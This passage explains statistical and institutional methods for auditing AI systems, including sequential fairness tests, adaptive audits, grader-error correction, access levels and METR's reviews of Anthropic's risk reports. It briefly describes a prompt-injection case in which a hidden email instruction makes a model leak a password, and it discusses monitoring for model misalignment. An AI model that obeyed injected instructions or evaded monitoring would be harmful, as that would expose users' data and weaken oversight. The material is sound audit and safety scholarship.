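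How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a wrong verdict would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To satisfy this regulator that a model has half the failure rate of an unsafe one, a developer would need to run 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 100, and 92,097 if it fails on 1 in 10,000.

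Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a team of experts breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts provide when the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000. But if the team also broke 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Interpreting a failure therefore requires the team's success rates on both unsafe and acceptable models. Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports even the rate on unsafe models. Measuring that rate requires a reference model known to have the fault.

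Kaur also warns against counting each probe in such an attack as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial.

The opposite conclusion, that a model does fail, is hard to establish too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful outputs, the standard exact interval has a lower bound of zero. The auditor then cannot rule out that the model never fails, even if it would fail regularly among millions of users.

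### Testing against a tolerance

When data are inconclusive, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. A statistical test starts from a default claim, the *null hypothesis*, and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely if it were true. For the screening tool, 150 applicants are too few to reject either default, so the tool passes if it is presumed to comply and does not pass if it is presumed to violate the rule until the employer shows otherwise. A criterion should therefore state the default as well as the tolerance.

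Many fairness tests use "no difference between the groups" as the null hypothesis. This suits audits badly, because with enough data the auditor would reject it for a difference too small to matter. Auditors can test against a tolerance instead. Writing δ for the largest gap the rule allows, the hypotheses are:

H0: gap ≤ δ (the system complies)

H1: gap > δ (the system violates the rule)

The auditor still has to decide how much data to collect. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sample size needed depends on how far the system is from compliance, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Cautious auditors collect far too much data, and in privacy testing, the paper's field, samples can be a hundred or a thousand times larger than necessary.

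Checking an ordinary significance test after every new observation, and stopping once the result is significant, raises the chance of a false alarm above the test's stated rate. Kutta and colleagues simulated 1,000 analysts who did this on data for which the null hypothesis was true. Each individual test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but by the 200th observation about 24% of the analysts had wrongly rejected the null hypothesis. That share would approach 100% if they carried on indefinitely.

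### A sequential fairness audit

*Sequential* tests let an auditor look at the data repeatedly. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents one for fairness audits. The auditor sends people's records to the system one at a time and updates a likelihood ratio after each answer. The ratio compares how probable the answers are under the best-fitting pair of selection rates with a gap above δ and under the best-fitting pair with a gap of at most δ.

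The audit reports a violation once the answers are 16 times as probable under the best violating explanation as under the best complying one (a log ratio of 2.77). It reports compliance once they are about 4.8 times as probable under the best complying explanation (a log ratio of −1.56). With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the 150 applicants in the hiring example give a ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of a violation, so the audit would continue.

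Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used two datasets, 2018 census survey records from California and an older benchmark called Adult. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income, and the gap in true positive rates, which counts only actual high earners. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a budget of 4,000 queries, and ran each audit 20 times with the records in a different random order.

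In some audits the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions. In others the auditor also saw its probability scores, or its *logits*, the raw values that the model turns into probabilities. The table gives the usual outcome and the average number of queries for one of the models.

| Data and metric | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, prediction rate | 9.2 points | Violation, 2,349 | Violation, 2,157 | Violation, 708 |
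| Adult, prediction rate | 17.2 points | Violation, 191 | Violation, 94 | Violation, 77 |
| California, true positive rate | 2.0 points | Compliance, 2,711 | Compliance, 1,060 | Inconclusive, 3,329 |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 points | Inconclusive, 2,751 | Inconclusive, 2,757 | Inconclusive, 2,512 |

The distance between the model's prediction gap and the tolerance explains much of this. The evidence in each query grows roughly with the square of that distance, so an auditor needs about four times as many queries when the distance halves. The gap was 12.2 points above the tolerance on Adult and only 4.2 points above it on the California data, where the decisions-only audit took twelve times as many queries. If the true gap equalled the tolerance, no number of queries would give the auditor a sound basis for a verdict.

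In the last row, the model violated the tolerance by 2.5 points, and only 3,362 people in the Adult test data had a high income. With such a small distance and so little data, 16 of the 20 decisions-only audits ended without a verdict. None wrongly cleared the model.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues compare this with a fixed-sample test, which got the Adult true positive rate right every time. It could not have been wrong, because it used all 3,362 people and the right answer was defined from those same people. The prediction-rate audits on the California data are a fairer comparison. For the model in the table, the fixed test used 4,000 queries and was right in 100% of runs, while the sequential audit used 2,349 on average and was right in 75%, with the remaining runs inconclusive.

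Richer outputs helped most with the prediction rate, where logits cut the number of queries by more than two-thirds on the California data. Richer outputs gave no consistent advantage for true positive rates. With logits, the audit usually failed to clear a model that the decisions-only audit cleared.

The score and logit audits also have a validity problem. They compare the groups' average scores or logits, and their tolerances are on a different scale. Two groups can have equal average scores but unequal selection rates, as the earlier example of two bell curves showed. An auditor therefore has to check a quick result from logits against actual decisions before using it to support a finding about those decisions.

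The stopping bounds of 2.77 and −1.56 come from a classical test of two exact hypotheses, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that these bounds guarantee a particular error rate here. In one setting, 2 of 20 audits (10%) wrongly reported a violation. The nominal rate is 5%, but 20 audits are too few to tell whether the method or chance caused the difference.

### When the auditor chooses what to test next

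Human auditors rarely test records in random order. If a model gets two chemistry questions wrong, auditors ask more about chemistry. They also stop when they feel they have seen enough, often after only 10 to 50 cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an audit can prove.

It cannot estimate the model's average accuracy, because the auditor has deliberately looked for hard cases. Zhou and colleagues instead set up two competing null hypotheses:

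- *The model's null hypothesis* is that the system has no failure mode. In every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of the inputs, its accuracy is at least *q*.
- *The auditor's null hypothesis* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of *m* tests, and from then on will keep choosing subgroups with accuracy below *q*.

The system fails if the auditor rejects the model's null hypothesis, and passes this particular audit if the auditor rejects their own.

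To test these claims, Zhou and colleagues use an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis that stays valid no matter when the auditor stops. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis on each test. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler cannot expect to end with more than 1 unit under any stopping rule. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% error rate, α is 0.05, so the auditor may reject the null hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

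The simplest bet compares the required accuracy, *q*, with a lower accuracy that the auditor suspects, *q* − δ. This δ is unrelated to the tolerance for a fairness gap. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the evidence by the answer's probability at the lower accuracy divided by its probability at the required one.

Suppose the required accuracy is 0.9 and the assumed drop is 0.2, so the auditor bets on an accuracy of 0.7. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1, which is 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Three straight failures bring the evidence to 27, above the threshold of 20. Three failures and two successes bring it only to about 16, so the auditor has to continue testing.

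The bet is fair when the system just meets the requirement. At an accuracy of 0.9, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3, which is 1 before rounding. If the true accuracy is 0.7, as the auditor suspects, the evidence usually grows and passes 20 after about 20 tests. But if the true accuracy is 0.85, the evidence tends to shrink even though the system fails the requirement, because the auditor has bet on a much larger drop.

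Zhou and colleagues offer versions that lessen this problem. One revises the assumed accuracy after each answer. Another splits the initial stake among bets that start at different times, which helps if the auditor needs a while to find the weak spot.

A pass takes longer to establish. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget of *m* tests is used up, the probability that a valid method detects that a system deserves to pass can't exceed the method's false-alarm rate, because the next test might always reveal the failure. The statistical test of the auditor's null hypothesis therefore starts only at test *m*. From then on, the two statistical tests run side by side, each with a threshold of 20, and the overall error rate stays at 5% because the two null hypotheses cannot both be true.

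A system may have a failure mode that the auditor's strategy will never find, in which case it would rightly pass this audit while still being faulty. Theorem 1 shows that if the strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, then as the budget *m* grows without limit, the system deserves to pass exactly when it has no failure mode. A strategy is asymptotically consistent if, whenever a subgroup with accuracy below *q* exists, the accuracy of the subgroups the strategy chooses eventually settles below *q*.

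This result holds only as the number of tests grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee after 40 tests, the budget in the main experiments. An auditor who tests only favourite topics may not meet the condition. Zhou and colleagues advise combining expert knowledge with a method that learns from the data and keeps exploring.

Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated the models' answers by assigning an accuracy to each subject and level, and made chemistry weak in some versions. They set the required accuracy at 0.85 and the limit at 250 questions, and ran each setting 100 times. The best adaptive method detected failures more often than audits that fixed their sampling plan in advance, which often passed faulty systems because few of their questions covered the weak subject. An ideal auditor who already knew the weak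 subject could reach a verdict in 15 to 25 questions. When the system had no failure mode, no method reported one.

A more realistic experiment tested a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human experts 88% of the time across 81 notes and 28 categories, but agreement within individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Eleven categories fell below the required accuracy of 83%. Over 40 runs, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were, and the best version again found failures most often. Another experiment, with simulated errors on bird photographs, gave similar results.

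The auditor in all three experiments was a program, so we don't yet know how well people's strategies work. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the auditor draws cases at random from the chosen subgroup. That assumption lets them count each case as evidence, whereas Kaur counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial. If auditors write their own questions, the result applies only to the kind of questions they write, which may differ from those users ask.

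Privacy auditors already use e-processes to save time. Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one person's data has little effect on a program's output, and auditors check it by running the program many times. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of samples needed to detect violations from 50,000 to a few hundred. For one common way of training models with this guarantee, its method detected violations before a single training run had finished.

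### When another model does the grading

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows whether each answer breaks the rule. When there are thousands of answers, auditors often have another language model grade them, and this grader makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real violations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it does not flag.

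Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers violate a rule, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are violations, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 acceptable answers, which is 198. In total it flags 288 answers, or 2.9%, which is nearly three times the true violation rate. This chatbot would fail an audit that allows a 2% violation rate, even though it complies.

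Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction first developed for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.0088/0.88, or 1%.

The correction needs the grader's error rates, which the auditor estimates by having people label some of the answers. When violations are rare, a small mistake in the estimated specificity makes the corrected rate badly wrong. An estimate of 99% would give a corrected rate of 2.1%, but an estimate of 97% would give a negative rate.

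Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty from the human labels in the confidence interval. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate θ is:

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the flagged rate among *n* graded answers. The specificity *s*₀ and sensitivity *s*₁ are estimated from human-labelled answers, using *m*₀ acceptable answers for *s*₀ and *m*₁ violations for *s*₁. With 10,000 graded answers, 500 labelled acceptable answers and 100 labelled violations, the interval is 1% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. About 93% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so grading another 100,000 answers would barely narrow the interval. The auditor should instead pay people to label more acceptable answers.

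In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled answers make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval of that width may be enough for a model's general accuracy, but it is too wide to be useful for a violation rate near 1%.

The correction can also make the result less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines the correction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. As the denominator gets smaller, the correction magnifies every error in the estimates.

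Reusing one set of labels to correct a grader's scores for several models is a subtler danger. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler tested it on biology questions with two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one of the graders, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared labels widened the gap to 33 points, and the entire confidence interval put Gemma behind.

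When Fiedler applied the same correction with separate labels for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, which relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor, got the direction right but put the lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the grader is poor. This matters when an auditor compares a model before and after an update, because the update may change how well the grader judges the answers.

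### Related test items

Tests often include groups of related items, such as ten versions of the same maths problem with different names and numbers. If a model gets one wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too, so an auditor learns less from ten related items than from ten unrelated ones.

Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per family and ρ is the correlation between items in the same family. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the 3,000 clean trials from earlier were 300 prompts in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, and the effective sample size is about 1,600. As a rough guide, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500.

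*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of using fewer templates to generate school maths problems for testing a small language model. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across different draws of problems was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent should have contained the true score 95% of the time, but did so only about half the time.

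The effect is weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, because tasks from the same project have less in common. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects provided only about as much evidence as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Auditors cannot reliably correct for correlation between tasks after the test if the tasks come from very few sources. If all the tasks come from one project, auditors can't tell from the results how much projects differ. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation beforehand from a pilot or earlier results. Widening the intervals accordingly brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98% for a model's average score on single attempts, but it worked less well when a model had 16 attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

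Repeated answers to one prompt also form a family. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published documentation of Claude 2, an earlier model. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, so there were 1,640 responses. Four out of 328 gives a usable interval, from 0.33% to 3.09%, for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But how often users receive a bad response depends on the share of responses that are bad, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were.

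### Many metrics at once

An audit may cover dozens of metrics and groups. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even if the system meets every requirement. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes two common kinds of correction for this problem.

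One kind of correction for multiple tests limits the chance of any false alarm. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, and the Holm method is a slightly less strict version. The other kind limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported violations. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times 0.05/*k*, and reports that result and all those before it.

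Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the auditor reports one violation. Holm's method gives the same result. Benjamini–Hochberg allows up to 0.0075 for the third value, so the auditor reports all three.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compares these methods in audits of language models for bias against combinations of characteristics, using test data with known biases planted in it. Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted biases, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct.

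Auditing tools for hiring have nonetheless adopted the less strict method. The tool in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies it to as many as 90 comparisons before producing a report. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines it with a tolerance and simulates audits of 1,000 people in 26 groups. With fewer than 40 people in each group, an auditor who corrects for 26 tests could easily miss real violations.

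The choice of correction should depend on what a finding leads to. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for deciding which groups to investigate further, since that investigation can rule out false alarms. If a single finding leads to a fine, Bonferroni or Holm is safer. Metrics from the same applicants are related, and the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method is valid only if the tests are independent or positively related. A version built on e-values, the quantities behind e-processes, is valid however the tests are related.

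These corrections protect the company being audited. The more metrics an auditor adds, the stronger the evidence needed for each violation, so a company could gain from an audit padded with irrelevant tests. An auditor can prevent this by choosing a short list of metrics before seeing any data. No correction is necessary if the company instead has to prove that it meets every requirement. A system that violates one requirement could then pass the audit only by passing that requirement's test by luck, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other tests there are.

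## What must the auditor be able to see?

An auditor with only a login to the screening tool could calculate its impact ratio, but could not find out whether the vendor knew about a disparity before selling the tool. An auditor who also had the model file, the design documents and access to the engineers could do both.

With *black-box access*, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. *White-box access* gives the auditor the full model, including its weights. None of these shows how a company makes decisions, so auditors may also ask for documents, interviews with staff, and records of the computing power the company has used.

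| Access | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the system behaves on the inputs tested, and how often it fails on inputs like them | Why it behaves that way, or that it has no untested faults |
| Grey-box | How likely a particular answer is, even if it never appears in testing | The total chance of every harmful answer |
| White-box | A stronger search for faults, and a check for abilities that a refusal hides | Proof that no fault exists, or how people use the model |
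| Documents | What the company planned, tested and knew | That staff did what the documents describe |
| Staff | How people really work, and which records matter | How often the model fails |
| Computing records | How much computing the company used, and when | What the resulting model does |

### Looking at the model

Suppose an auditor with black-box access sends the screening tool 200 pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year career break. If the version with the break scores lower in 180 pairs, the tool evidently penalises career breaks in applications of this kind. The auditor still doesn't know whether the developers intended the penalty or the tool picked it up from old hiring decisions. An auditor who hadn't thought to test career breaks would have missed the penalty.

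Grey-box access can reveal replies too rare to turn up in a test. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To find the chance of a particular reply, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. For a harmful five-token reply, these might be 0.001, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.0006, or 1 in 1,600. An auditor who could only collect replies would need about 4,900 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

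The result is a lower bound on the model's failure rate for that prompt, because other wordings could be just as harmful. It can therefore support a finding that the model breaks a rule, but never that it complies. In fairness audits, richer outputs can also reduce the number of queries needed for some metrics.

White-box access is most useful when the model is simple. Suppose the screening tool used this formula, in which the degree and the career break each count as 1 or 0:

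score = 40 + 5 × years of experience + 10 × relevant degree − 12 × career break

If a model scores applicants with a simple formula, anyone who reads the formula can see that, for example, a career break always subtracts exactly 12 points, so auditors don't need to test a sample of applicants. A large neural network has no single term for career breaks, so auditors have to use indirect methods. They can compute *gradients*, which measure how much a small change to part of the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can examine the model's internal activity while it answers. They can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

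A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the information, and an auditor can test for this by fine-tuning the model. If a few hundred training examples are enough to make it answer, someone who stole the weights could train it to answer too. But if fine-tuning fails, another method might still work, so even a white-box auditor can't prove that the ability is absent.

### Looking at the company

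Documents are the best evidence of what a company knew. If a vendor's test report from March gives an impact ratio of 0.71 and the vendor released the tool in April, the auditor can conclude that the vendor knew about the disparity when it released the tool. The auditor could not establish this by querying the tool. But the vendor usually chooses which documents to hand over, and a written procedure is weak evidence that anybody follows it.

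Interviews can fill part of that gap. A recruiter might mention that nobody looks past the first screen of candidates, which no policy document would record. Kim and colleagues wrote separate interview questions for everyone connected with a system, from the leaders who commission it to the people it affects. They combined the answers with an analysis of data, models and test results, and tried the method on a system that tagged business documents at a large private firm and another that allocated housing assistance for a public agency.

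Kim and colleagues treat process and outcomes as complementary but incomplete evidence. They do not try to show that a good process causes good outcomes, so an auditor shouldn't infer a low failure rate from a well-run team. Staff can misremember or protect their employer, so auditors have to check their important answers against records.

Computing records answer a different sort of question. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Suppose a company trained a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, for 30 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

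10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

This is just over the threshold. If the company had declared only 20 days of training, the total would have been 0.69 × 10^25, and the presumption would not have applied. Logs of which chips were busy could reveal the missing ten days, but the auditor would need a record of each job to tell whether the chips were training this model or doing something else, such as serving customers. Even complete job records would not show how the finished model behaves.

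### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on outputs. At the time, most outside audits of leading models used black-box access alone. The paper argues that auditors with only this access search for faults inefficiently because they have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, whereas gradients can point to those inputs.

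Black-box auditors also cannot test the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may combine a model with a filter that blocks harmful answers. If the auditor sees only refusals, the model may be safe, or the filter may be blocking its harmful answers. In the second case, someone who finds a way round the filter could get those answers. Casper and colleagues add that outputs give little reliable insight into why a system made a decision or how to fix it.

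Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access as well as "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as training methods, data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They propose technical, physical and legal safeguards because developers worry that this access would leak trade secrets or the model itself. A company could, for example, let auditors run white-box tests remotely without downloading the weights, have them work on secure premises, or bind them by contract.

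More access permits more scrutiny, since a white-box auditor can also run every black-box test. But black-box access is enough for some criteria. To check for an impact ratio of at least 0.8, for example, an auditor mainly needs the system's decisions, and the weights would add little. Access also matters more for a pass than for a fail. A single harmful answer proves that a chatbot can give one, however little else the auditor saw, while the strength of a clean result as evidence depends heavily on how well the auditor could search.

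*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that this access gives the least ambiguous evidence because auditors can definitively attribute an output to the system. The company doesn't have to reveal its code or data. The same test works on systems built in different ways, even after the developer changes the training method. It also takes few enough resources to repeat often, and auditors can use hypothetical cases to test a system before release.

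Output-only audits need little cooperation from the company, and sometimes none, as with ProPublica's work on COMPAS. If an auditor publishes the prompts and scoring rules used to test a public chatbot, a critic with an ordinary account can repeat the test, at least while the company still offers the same version. Few people could repeat an audit based on confidential files.

The two papers disagree less than their positions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions or show whether they followed good practice, and do not always provide what a court would need. They would often add grey-box access or other information. They disagree with Casper and colleagues about full access to how a system was built, which they consider often unnecessary because an audit tailored to each system's inner workings could not be used on a large scale.

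Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much access to add by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. Once somebody has set the claim, the burden of proof and the tolerable error rates, the auditor can work out what evidence the test requires. For example, outputs are enough to test a claim that a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests, but testing a claim that the developer never trained it on medical records requires access to the training data. This approach is a better guide than a general preference for more or less access, although it only works for claims precise enough to test.

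### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. At higher levels, auditors see more, take less on trust and examine more of the company.

| Level | Access and methods | What the conclusion covers | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Feasible, and equal to the best current practice |
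| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements | More of the risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can detect any significant deception by the company | The same range, with such deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

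Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier developers, those whose systems are no more than about a year behind the best. They judged the top two levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons, and called for research and early trials.

To see why AAL-4 is so demanding, suppose a company has had ten safety incidents and gives the auditor files on nine. At AAL-1, the auditor might read them carefully and reach a sound conclusion about those nine incidents. An AAL-4 auditor would have to discover that a tenth incident had happened. This requires evidence that the company cannot edit, such as logs that go straight to the auditor as the system creates them.

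Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company is reluctant to share material, a few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse data too sensitive for any outsider to see, although the auditor would need a reason to trust the result. Cryptographic proofs might let auditors confirm some facts without learning the secrets behind them.

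### Abstraction errors

The higher levels cover the whole company because correct findings about one part can mislead. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when an auditor examines a partial or simplified object and treats the result as conclusive about the risk from the whole system or organisation. They divide a developer into digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and argue that risk comes from the interaction of all three. The hypothetical cases below show how a correct finding about each can mislead.

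An auditor tests a model in a chat window and finds that it never reveals passwords. The company then connects the model to employees' email. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the model follows them and forwards a password. The auditor's finding was correct, but the auditor had not tested the model with the email access that made the leak possible.

A similar error occurs when auditors examine only what the public can use. They might find that a chatbot's filters work well, while the company's own engineers use a stronger model without those filters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included an unreleased model called Model 2 in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). An audit of only Anthropic's public products would have missed it.

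When auditing hardware, the auditor might confirm that the main data centre protects a model's weights against theft. But if engineers keep a second copy on rented machines with weaker security, a thief would target that copy instead. When auditing governance, the auditor might confirm from the minutes that a safety committee approved every release, as the rules require. But interviews might reveal that the committee received the test results an hour before each launch and had never delayed one. The finding that the company followed its procedure would be true, but it would provide little evidence of whether the procedure reduces risk.

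Changes to a system's configuration after an audit can cause the same kind of mistake. An auditor can avoid these mistakes without examining everything, as long as the audit's conclusion covers only what the auditor examined. A company draws too broad a conclusion when it cites a test of one model as evidence that the company is safe.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 15, 2026. The part of the argument about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on a chain of claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

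METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

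Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or training. That reasoning weakens as models become more capable, so the verdict will not hold for long. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

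The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

The review is good evidence that confidential documents can change an auditor's mind, even when the company wrote them. It is weaker evidence about the company itself, because reviewers who see one document can test whether its argument is coherent but cannot tell what its writers left out.

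METR had much more information in November, when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

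The public and private versions also described the speed-up differently. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above 2 was plausible. From the private data, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number, but a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

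According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions publicly but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even with access to it, METR could not be certain of the answer.

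Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR had run a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

An auditor who sees confidential evidence can reach a better-informed conclusion, but outsiders may have to take it on trust. Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access does not remove this drawback. Outsiders can often check an output-only audit themselves. An auditor could combine the two approaches by testing the public product with published methods and using confidential access for questions that outputs can't answer.

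### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He commits Anthropic to the plan whatever other companies do.

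The proposal responds to selective disclosure. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators who can investigate for themselves rely less on what the company chooses to disclose.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Under the same terms, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

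Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that its arrangement with METR had begun. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly matching those of the risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

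These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, in which METR saw one document and Anthropic held a veto. They also remove part of the organisational obstacle to AAL-3, at least at one company, because outsiders can now search for evidence themselves rather than rely on what is selected for them. AAL-4 still looks distant, because evaluators who work on the company's laptops and search its records with its tools would struggle to rule out a determined effort to hide something.

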